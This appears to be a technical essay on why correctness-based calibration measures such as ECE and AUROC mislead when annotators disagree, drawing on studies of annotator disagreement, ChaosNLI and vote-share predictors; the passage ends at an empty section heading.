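# The limits of correctness-based uncertainty measures when people disagree about the answer

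## What calibration measures and what it assumes

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to measure how far one can rely on a model's answer. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers mostly want this measure to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers, 146 of which tested their measure by how well it tracked correctness. Such a test needs a correct answer for every item. Trivia and arithmetic questions have one, but people also use language models to judge whether a remark is offensive, whether a reply is sarcastic or what emotion a message expresses, and careful readers disagree on questions like these.

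Five people read a post on a discussion site and a reply to it. Three call the reply sarcastic and two do not. What should a good model output for that reply?

Items of this sort are common. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes an open competition built on data where people disagree. One of its datasets holds 18,778 post-and-reply pairs from Twitter and Reddit, each with about five judgements of whether the reply is ironic. Another holds sarcasm judgements from four to six people per item. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces the sarcasm judgements to yes or no and reports that, on average, 76% of the people who judged an item sided with its majority. Roughly one in four therefore voted the other way, either from carelessness or from a different but reasonable reading.

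An annotator is a person who assigns a label to an item. The human label distribution is the share of a whole population of annotators that would give the reply each label. Nobody observes this distribution directly, but the vote share among the five annotators, here 0.6 for "sarcastic" and 0.4 for "not sarcastic", estimates it. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make the same idea precise by treating each annotator's label as an independent draw from one fixed distribution for that text.

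The majority label is the one most annotators chose, and evaluations usually treat it as the right answer. The sampled label is the one given by a randomly drawn annotator. If 60% of annotators chose "sarcastic", a model that gives that answer is right under the majority label and has a 0.6 probability of being right under a sampled label. A stated confidence of 60% is therefore exactly correct for the sampled label but 40 points too low for the majority label.

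### Two tests of a confidence score

The probability a model gives to the answer it chose is its confidence. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the definition most later work relies on comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. Write Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then requires, for every value p between 0 and 1:

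P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this directly. So one sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of those predictions that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

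The ECE depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose a model gives four replies with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the second is wrong. If the bins are split at 0.75, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.5, while the lower bin has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 1. The gap is 0.35 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.35. If the same four predictions are placed in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0.

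A sample of four predictions exaggerates the problem, but larger samples have it too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Its authors point out the problem and therefore prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score needs no bins, so the four predictions above score 0.225 however they are grouped. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

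The other common test looks only at whether the model tends to rank its right answers above its wrong ones in confidence. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0.5. In the example, each of the three right answers can be paired with the wrong one, and only the right answer at 0.9 outranks the error at 0.8. The AUROC is therefore one third, which is worse than chance, even though the same four predictions can be made to look perfectly calibrated.

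The tests can come apart in either direction. Liang and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero and ranks nothing. For the reverse there is a striking case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, where Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis and then let it try. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, and it solved nine. The ECE was 0.513, which is dreadful. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a chance in the fifties, and three of the eight to which it gave a chance in the eighties. A mathematician could have used these numbers to decide where to start, though certainly not to predict how many proofs would arrive.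 (The model had picked the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 50% or better, so the study has nothing on how it rates problems it expects to fail.)

Whether uncertainty scores need to be calibrated depends on how they are used. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, noting that calibration concerns whether scores match the probability of being correct, while researchers often judge scores by their usefulness in decisions such as when to abstain. A system that hands its least certain tenth of cases to a person only needs to rank the cases, but one that weighs the harm of an error against the harm of a delay needs the probabilities themselves. Most of the correctness papers in Liang and colleagues' survey (81 of 146) report only ranking measures.

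### Who decides what counts as right

ECE and AUROC both require each answer to be labelled correct or incorrect. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, call the usual way of evaluating uncertainty "correctness prediction". Researchers seldom discuss the labels, but *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) lists among its limitations that measuring calibration and AUROC assumes access to the true answers.

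The assumption is harmless for the conjectures, since a computer checked the proofs. For the sarcastic reply, someone has to decide whether the model's answer is correct, usually by comparing it with the majority label. Baan and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that the standard definition of calibration implicitly assumes the human label distribution puts all its weight on one label. If it does, the majority label and the sampled label are always the same, so it doesn't matter which is used. But when annotators split three to two, ECE can rate a model as miscalibrated even if its probabilities match the vote shares exactly.

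Lu and colleagues reach a similar view by starting from the data. They argue that uncertainty on subjective tasks often comes from the text and from differences between people, and that a measure built to detect the model's mistakes is badly suited to it. A user who has to act on a single label may reasonably want to know whether it is the majority label, but that is a separate question from how divided people are, and a score for one is no evidence about the other.

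### Where the uncertainty comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and researchers can estimate its uncertainty from several kinds of output. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) sort the methods into families in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. The most direct method uses token probabilities. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. When the answer is a single label, such as "sarcastic", the probability of that label can serve as the model's confidence.

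Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how much the answers vary. The standard measure of this variation is entropy, which is zero when all the probability lies on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. In free text, however, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, therefore groups answers that imply each other and takes the entropy over the groups. Across 30 combinations of task and model, its average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings. With only two possible labels, there is little to group, and the method reduces to the entropy of the label frequencies.

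Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. This stated confidence is a number or a phrase such as "very likely" that the model includes in its answer, and it is available even when a company does not expose token probabilities. Some other methods use the model's internal activations, typically by training a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer will be correct.

None of these procedures establishes what its number is a probability of. *ConfidenceBench* prompts models for a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 is the chance level for a question with four options, so the number is the probability that the answer is correct. Lu and colleagues also have their model state a "confidence", between 0.5 and 1, but they train it to match the share of annotators who chose the label. A reader could not tell from the two figures alone that they mean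 different things.

### The chance of being right and the share of people

This ambiguity reflects an older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the true distribution of answers, which remains even for a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's own error about that distribution, which better data or training could reduce. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature. To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6 instead of 5, an error that randomness in the world can't explain.

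Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what information the model is given, as Liang and colleagues stress. If the model has only the text of the post and the reply, a three-to-two split among readers is aleatoric. Part of that split may become predictable if the model is also told who is reading.

Methods that output one number generally mix the two kinds of uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not separate them. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with an example. Given an X-ray, a model assigns a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half of all such patients would need one. Or the scan may be clear, but the model cannot distinguish between two clear cases. A better model would reduce the uncertainty only in the second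 situation.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to human labels. It finds that NLP researchers interpret the same model output in two ways. Some treat the probability as the chance that the model's answer is right. This is a claim about groups of items, which one can check by collecting every answer the model gave with confidence 0.9 and counting how many were right. Others treat it as the share of people who would choose the label, which is a claim about each item and has to be checked by asking many people about that item. The paper links the first interpretation to epistemic uncertainty and the second to aleatoric uncertainty.

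Much of the confusion comes from how people explain calibration. They often say that an event to which a model gives 70% should happen 70% of the time, but the event could be an annotator choosing the label or the model's answer matching the official one. Baan and colleagues argue that the output distribution should represent the spread of human labels, and that a separate mechanism should estimate the chance of error. They have a good statistical reason, which is that ordinary training fits the model to the labels it is shown and so pushes its probabilities towards label frequencies, if towards anything. The training procedure does not represent doubt about whether the fitted frequencies are correct.

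The probability that a randomly sampled person chooses a label can differ widely from the probability that most people would choose it. For example, one model might put all its probability on 60% of people choosing "sarcastic", while a second splits its probability evenly between 90% and 30% of people choosing it. The second model's expected share is also 60%, so under each model's own distribution, the probability that a sampled label is "sarcastic" is 0.6. But the first model assigns probability 1 to "sarcastic" being the majority label in the population, while the second assigns only 0.5.

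| | Share is surely 0.6 | Share is 0.9 or 0.3, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share choosing A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that A is the majority label | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy, in bits | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.30 |
| Chance that two random annotators disagree | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The entropy rows follow a decomposition that Ahdritz and colleagues use. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average distribution. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the distributions the model considers possible, and the rest is epistemic. (In the right-hand column, the sum of the parts differs from the total by 0.01 because of rounding.) Both models have a total uncertainty just under 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin. For the first model, all of that uncertainty comes from disagreement among people, so further training would not reduce it.

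To answer the question about the sarcastic reply, then, a model needs at least two numbers: the share of people who would call it sarcastic, and how sure the model is of that share. Checking the second number requires at least two labels per reply, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose each model makes its prediction on many replies, and its beliefs are accurate for the group as a whole. With one annotator per reply, 60% of the labels are A for both models. With two annotators per reply, the pairs disagree on 48% of the first model's items and 30% of the second's. Ahdritz and colleagues build their method on this observation, and *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) treats the two-label case for yes-or-no questions, where the model outputs an expected share and a variance. Once pairs of labels have confirmed both outputs, the variance can be read as epistemic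 uncertainty. For the two models above, it would be 0 and 0.09. Most language data sets, as Baan and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, record only one annotation per text, and on those the two models would look the same no matter how many texts were collected.

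## Why people label the same text differently

If the two people who heard no sarcasm in the reply had clicked the wrong button, the three-to-two split would be an error in the data, and a model that predicted it would be predicting noise. Lu and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the text and to differences between people. They cite two papers that support this claim, though less firmly than the citation suggests. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorts the causes of disagreement about offensive tweets. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much better a model predicts a label when its input includes who gave it.

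### Offensive tweets

Sandri and colleagues distinguish four causes of disagreement. Sloppy annotation produces plainly wrong labels, such as "offensive" for a harmless tweet about art. Ambiguity comes mostly from figurative language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or rhetorical questions, and from quotations that a reader can mistake for the writer's own opinion. Missing information causes disagreement when a tweet makes little sense without its thread or link, or uses slang that some readers don't know. Subjectivity covers texts that readers may understand but still react to differently, as when one person takes a swear word as an insult and another barely notices it.

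The tweets came from *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a collection of more than 10,000 English tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowd workers judged whether each tweet was offensive. A trained linguist then read 2,574 tweets on which the workers disagreed and wrote down the likely cause or causes. The counts below use the cause the linguist thought most probable.

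| Main cause | Tweets split 3 to 2 | Tweets split 4 to 1 | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

Finding only twelve careless labels in 2,574 tweets is weak evidence that carelessness is rare, because this method could hardly have found many more. The linguist saw the tweets but knew nothing about the workers, and so had to infer "personal bias", a large subtype of subjectivity, from whether a tweet's topic was politically divisive. All three topics in the collection are divisive, so a worker who clicked at random on a tweet about Donald Trump would probably have been counted under subjectivity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, makes the related point that this taxonomy treats the annotator's identity as something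 to infer from the text. Strict quality control had also removed poor workers before the linguist started, which Sandri and colleagues give as the probable reason for the low count.

The split between the other three causes is also uncertain. A second linguist coded 200 of the tweets, and Cohen's kappa was 0.591, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and subjectivity most often appeared together with missing information. So the 66% depends a good deal on which cause the linguist put first.

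The pattern of votes gives a better reason to doubt that carelessness explains the disagreement. Suppose all five workers think a tweet is harmless, but each clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. About 20% of such tweets will then get one stray vote, and about 2% will get two. Independent slips produce roughly ten times as many four-to-one splits as three-to-two splits, so they can't easily explain a data set with many three-to-two splits. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* to build a test set of high-disagreement items. They keep only items with at least two dissenters because they consider noise a less likely explanation for those. The argument assumes that slips are independent, but a badly worded instruction could lead several workers into the same mistake.

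### Knowing who gave the label

A stable difference between people should show up across texts. Someone who found the last ten swear words offensive will probably find the next one offensive too, whereas an accidental mislabel doesn't help predict how that person will label other texts.

Deng and colleagues tested this on eight existing data sets. They trained BERT and similar language models, all small by current standards, to predict the label a particular annotator gave a particular text. One version of each model received only the text. The other versions also received a learned list of numbers representing the annotator, a list computed from the labels the annotator had given other texts, or both. They tested the models on new texts labeled by the same annotators.

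When a small BERT model was given information about the person labeling each text, its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 64.6% on a sentiment data set with five labels, from 63.0% to 70.0% on emotions, and from 54.3% to 58.2% on judging which of two texts is funnier. Random error in the labels cannot produce gains like these. But much of the improvement may come from how people use the scale rather than how they read the texts. A person who avoids the ends of a five-point scale is also predictable, and a version that used only a person's past labels reached 62.9% on sentiment.

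On offensive tweets, accuracy rose only from 75.1% to 76.7%. These tweets come from the collection that Sandri and colleagues coded, and Lu and colleagues count about 17% of the votes on them as going against the majority. If subjectivity is the main cause of two thirds of the splits, one would expect a worker's past labels to explain more of those votes. Perhaps 60 labels per worker, the average here, are too few to learn from, although the sentiment annotators averaged only 41. Perhaps past labels are a poor guide to how someone will react to a new political joke. Many workers might also have answered differently on another day, in which case no record of their opinions could help much.

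For people who were not in the training data, the extra information brought no real gain on any of the five larger data sets, and on sentiment it lowered accuracy from 43.9% to at best 40.8%. For these people, a model can only predict how readers in general would divide over the label.

### More votes and more context

People also disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, even though this seems more a matter of fact than offensiveness, which is partly a matter of taste. In natural language inference, an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or left open (neutral). In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate each of several hundred such pairs on a slider from definitely false to definitely true, instead of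 choosing a label. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement is noise around one right answer, the ratings for a sentence pair should form a single bell curve, perhaps a wide one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could use more than one to the rest, and compared how well each model predicted the ten. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted better. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Collecting more ratings would show that split more clearly but would not settle the question. Most pairs had a single peak, though, which is compatible with one shared answer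 and a lot of noise.

In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The experiment tested whether people disagree because they imagine different situations when context is missing. Raters saw either two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. But after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that picnicking was ruled out, while a smaller group still thought the question was open.

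Long paragraphs also tire people, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski admit, and tired people answer more erratically. Erratic answers widen a curve without giving it a second peak, so the improvement in fit from allowing extra curves is a better measure of whether people are divided. That improvement rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed about the same for paragraphs, at 0.22. Fatigue may therefore explain the extra spread for paragraphs, but it is less likely to explain the division that appeared with full sentences. Readers who disagree about an unclear tweet might still disagree after seeing the rest of the thread.

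### Labels that their own authors reject

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether they stood by their labels, which the earlier studies had not done. The answers are the best evidence here that mistakes make up a substantial part of disagreement. Four annotators, including students of computational linguistics, labelled 500 inference items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give more than one label per item and had to write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

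Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. By this test, 749 of 878 labels survived and about 15% were errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so about a third of the surplus over one label per item disappeared once people had reviewed their own work. The 15% is far higher than the 0.5% in the tweet table, but the two figures measure different things. The linguist looked for labels that no sensible person could defend, while the annotators here withdrew labels that had seemed fine to them earlier. The items were also contested from the start, so the 15% is weak evidence about the error rate in ordinary data.

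A label's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was an error. Crowd workers had earlier cast 100 votes on each of the same items. Among the 100 labels with the fewest crowd votes, the people who had given them later judged 35 to be errors, compared with about 15 expected in a random choice of 100 labels. The other 65 were still acceptable to at least one person who had given them, so deleting rare labels would remove more defensible readings than mistakes.

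An annotator's later rejection of their own reason for a label doesn't prove the label was an error either. In one example, the premise is that the price of a newspaper insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that such inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives cents, not dollars, and later rejected that reason. The label is therefore an error by the study's definition, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason. The annotators had also read each other's reasons before judging, and some may have been persuaded by them.

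In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these judgements to find out where the variation comes from. They used a statistical model to estimate how much the odds of accepting a label vary with the item, the label's writer, the judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. The judge mattered most (a standard deviation of 1.08 in log-odds), closely followed by the item (0.97), then the pairing (0.48) and the writer (0.13). They conclude that the task is better described as having several coherent readings than as having a single true answer that people sometimes miss.

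I would put less weight on the largest number than they do.

The judge's effect may only reflect strictness. Some people accept most explanations and others are hard to convince, and this difference can be stable even if they all read the sentences the same way. The effect of the pairing is more relevant to the question, because it means certain people keep accepting each other's reasoning. However, this result comes from four people, and Chew and colleagues warn that a shared shortcut or shared training could produce the same pattern.

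### What a vote share hides

Someone can also accept an old reason for a label and still choose a different label when judging the item again. Data sets with repeated judgements by the same people are rare, as Chew and colleagues point out, and adding more annotators does not make up for the lack of repeated judgements.

In an invented example, two people judge twice whether each of two remarks is offensive. For "You're being ridiculous", one person answers yes both times and the other answers no both times. For "Oh, that's just perfect", they disagree in the first round and both switch answers in the second. The vote is 50/50 in every round for both remarks, even though the two people firmly disagree about the first remark and are each torn about the second.

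Let q be the probability that a given person would call the remark offensive if asked afresh, and let p be the average of q over the whole population. With two equal camps, q is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. If everyone is torn, q is 0.5 for each person. In both cases p is 0.5, and a thousand people with one vote each would produce the same range of results. Ni and colleagues' screening rule doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because torn readers produce three-to-two splits as often as firm camps do.

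A second label from the same person does help. Two different people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a person asked twice changes the answer with probability 2q(1 − q), provided the second answer does not depend on the first. Averaging the latter over people and dividing gives the part of the disagreement that exists within individuals:

within-person share = average of 2q(1 − q) / 2p(1 − p)

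Dividing how often people change their answer when asked again by how often two people's answers differ gives 0 for firm camps and 1 when everyone is equally torn. If a quarter of people are firmly on each side and half are torn, a quarter of repeat answers will change and half of all pairs of answers from different people will differ, so the ratio is 0.5. This ratio also limits what a model can gain from knowing the reader. In a population of firm camps, the model could in principle predict every vote, but all it can learn about a torn reader is that they are torn.

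Repeat labels are an imperfect measure of hesitation. People who remember their first answer may repeat it for consistency, and people who have since changed their minds will seem undecided when they are not. Slips also count as changed answers, but a set of obvious items can correct for them. If people slip 5% of the time, about 9.5% of their repeat answers will change even where nobody has any doubt, so only changes above that rate on a contested item suggest real hesitation.

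Asking each annotator for a confidence rating takes only one session. Annotators with firm views should report high confidence and those who are torn should report low confidence, though some people sound sure about everything. The rating has to be separate from the answer. On Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider, the middle meant that the premise leaves the hypothesis open, so a person who was certain of this and a person who couldn't decide might well have chosen the same position.

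Written reasons can show which reading a person had in mind and whether it rests on a misreading, which confidence ratings and repeat labels cannot. They are weaker evidence of conviction, because people can write a sensible defence of a guess. They also take a lot of time. Each annotator in *VariErr NLI* spent about 26 hours on labels and reasons and another 15 on the later judgements, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four annotators combined. A project with less money could collect reasons for a sample of contested items and ask for confidence ratings and a few repeat labels on the rest.

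## A perfect predictor of human votes that ECE marks as miscalibrated

When items have enough votes, one can check how ECE scores a model that predicts those votes perfectly. Baan and colleagues did this in a 2022 paper and found that the perfect predictor had a worse ECE than an ordinary classifier that got a quarter of the items wrong.

Their data come from ChaosNLI. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built this collection by gathering 100 new votes on each of 4,645 existing items. Of these, 3,113 are premise-and-hypothesis pairs from two standard data sets, SNLI and MNLI. Each pair already had five labels, and Nie and colleagues picked pairs on which only three of the five agreed. The other 1,532 items belong to a different task, in which people choose the likelier of two explanations for a short story. (Baan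 and colleagues describe all the items as borderline cases, but this last group is a complete development set. Their experiment uses only the SNLI pairs, so nothing hangs on it.)

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement between workers as a quality check. They instead used control items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had given the same answer. New workers on the SNLI and MNLI pairs first had to get five of these right, and about 40% failed. After a short training phase, about one item in ten was a hidden control, and anyone whose accuracy on the controls fell below 75% had to stop. The remaining workers got about 92% of the controls right, so a few of the hundred votes on any item may still be mistakes.

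Some pairs stayed divided. Fifty people thought that a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise must be "falling to safety", and fifty thought the text left it open. Other splits nearly disappeared. Three of the five original annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the new hundred said that one can't tell. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For close calls like these, the label in an ordinary test set often depends on which five people happened to annotate the item.

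### Why the exact predictor fails

Take a predictor that outputs the exact vote shares for every item. Its chosen label is the one with the highest share, and this is by definition the majority label. If the majority label counts as correct, the predictor is never wrong (ties aside), and its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the majority share, which is below 1 wherever anyone dissents. Write s(x) for the majority share on item x. The gap in a bin is then 1 minus the average of s(x) in that bin, and averaging over the bins gives

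ECE = 1 − average of s(x)

The choice of bins makes no difference here, because confidence is never above accuracy and so no gap can cancel another.

An example with three items and two labels per item shows the consequence. The majority labels receive shares of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 of the votes. We measure how far a prediction is from the votes with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. With two labels, it equals the absolute error in either label's share.

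| Predictor | Probability given to the majority label | ECE | Mean distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact vote shares | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everything on the majority | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same for every item | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The predictor that puts all its probability on the majority label gets a perfect ECE. The one that matches the human votes exactly gets 0.25, the same as a predictor that captures the average level of agreement but not which items are contested. In the top two rows, each predictor's ECE equals the other's mean distance. This always holds, however many labels there are, because putting all the probability on the majority label gives a distance of 1 − s(x).

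Switching to a better metric doesn't fix this as long as the majority label remains the target. The Brier score is proper, but it also ranks the exact predictor below the one that predicts no disagreement, at 0.089 versus 0 (lower is better). AUROC can't be computed because there are no wrong answers. Baan and colleagues also tried classwise ECE, which checks every label's probability instead of only the top one, and the exact predictor again did worse than the ordinary classifier.

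A classifier usually outputs only one distribution, so if that distribution correctly predicts the vote shares, adjusting it to lower its ECE makes the predicted shares less accurate. ECE is arguably still working as intended if confidence means the chance of matching the majority label. A label with 55% of the votes is certain to match the majority, so its confidence should then be 1.

The argument also holds only if "correct" means "what most people said". When a right answer exists independently of the votes, vote shares can themselves be miscalibrated, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates.

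The size of the penalty depends on how many people vote, even though ECE is meant to measure the model. Suppose a predictor's confidence always equals the share of the population that favours the more popular label, and the official label is the majority vote of five people drawn from that population. A label favoured by 55% of the population becomes the official one only 59% of the time. For labels favoured by 75% and 95%, this rises to 90% and 99.9%. Over many such items, the predictor's ECE is about 0.08. With more annotators it climbs towards 0.25, so more careful labelling makes the same predictor look worse. With one annotator per item, ECE is zero. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accepts the criticism of ECE but keeps the measure in this single-annotator form.

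### Three measures that use the votes

Baan and colleagues propose three ways to compare the model's probabilities with the vote shares on each item. The entropy error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the vote shares, so it is positive when the model's probabilities are more spread out than the votes. The ranking score is the fraction of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the votes. The distribution error is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares.

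Suppose 60% of people choose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. Here is how three invented predictions would do:

| Prediction | Entropy error, in bits | Same order as the votes | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0 | no | 0.30 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.26 | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.41 | yes | 0.20 |

The entropy error does not depend on which label gets which share, so the prediction in the top row scores a perfect zero even though it swaps the two most popular labels. The ranking score ignores the size of the shares, and with two labels it is just accuracy against the majority. It is also unstable on the most contested items. In one ChaosNLI item, the premise states that "it's way past time to move it", and the hypothesis is that it cannot be moved, now or ever. The votes were 34 for entailment, 32 for neutral and 34 for contradiction. Baan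 and colleagues do not specify how to score such a tie, and when the counts are close but not tied, a couple of votes could reverse the order.

The distribution error is the strictest of the three, since it reaches zero only when every share is right. But it doesn't show in which direction a model errs. The lower two predictions in the table get the same 0.20, though one exaggerates the disagreement and the other plays it down. It also charges 0.10 for predicting 0.45 where the share is 0.55, which changes the majority, and the same 0.10 for predicting 0.85 where the share is 0.95, which changes very little. (Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule too, a claim that depends on having the full vote shares to compare with.)

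None of the three measures evaluates how sure the model is of the vote shares it predicts. All three need many votes per item, a drawback that the tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) also stresses.

### RoBERTa and the exact predictor

Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, on SNLI and tested it with and without temperature scaling on the 1,514 SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score for each label by one fitted number before turning the scores into probabilities. A number above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

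| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature 2 | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Mean size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By the formula above, an ECE of 0.25 means the majority share in these data averages 0.75, as in the three-item example.

Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but little of its distance from the votes. If the ECE is 0.03, average confidence must be within 0.03 of the accuracy, so between 0.71 and 0.77. The average majority share is also in that range. The scaled model's confidence is therefore about right on average, but its predictions are still off from the votes by 0.22 on a typical item because it misjudges which items people disagree about. Temperature scaling can hardly fix this, since it applies the same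 temperature to every item. The scaled model made fewer very large errors, but it also got fewer items almost exactly right. Its average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, which means its predictions went from too concentrated to too spread out.

The comparison is a little unfair to temperature scaling as a way of matching votes, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items. The 0.03 is therefore a best case for ECE, but another temperature might have brought the distance below 0.22.

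To judge whether 0.22 is large, they drew 20 of each item's 100 votes and used the sample's vote shares to predict the shares among all 100. On a two-label item with a 75–25 split, such a prediction is off by about 7 percentage points on average. They built two of these human predictors, and the distributions of their errors across items overlapped by 98%. RoBERTa's error distribution overlapped with the human one by 50%, and by 55% after temperature scaling.

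The 20 votes are among the 100 they are used to predict, which makes the human control look somewhat better than it should. Nie and colleagues avoided this overlap by recruiting 100 new people for a sample of 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. They measured Jensen–Shannon distance, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives different values from total variation distance. On the SNLI pairs, the new panel's distance from the old one was 0.06, while the best of nine models had a distance of 0.22. On the MNLI pairs, the new panel's distance was 0.07, and every model's was 0.31 or slightly more. Assigning each label a probability of one third would have given a distance of 0.30.

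These models date from 2018 to 2020 and their scores are outdated, but the derivation does not depend on the model, so it holds for any system tested this way. If someone improved the scaled RoBERTa until it predicted every vote share exactly, its ECE on these items would rise from 0.03 to 0.25.

### Larger models on the same items

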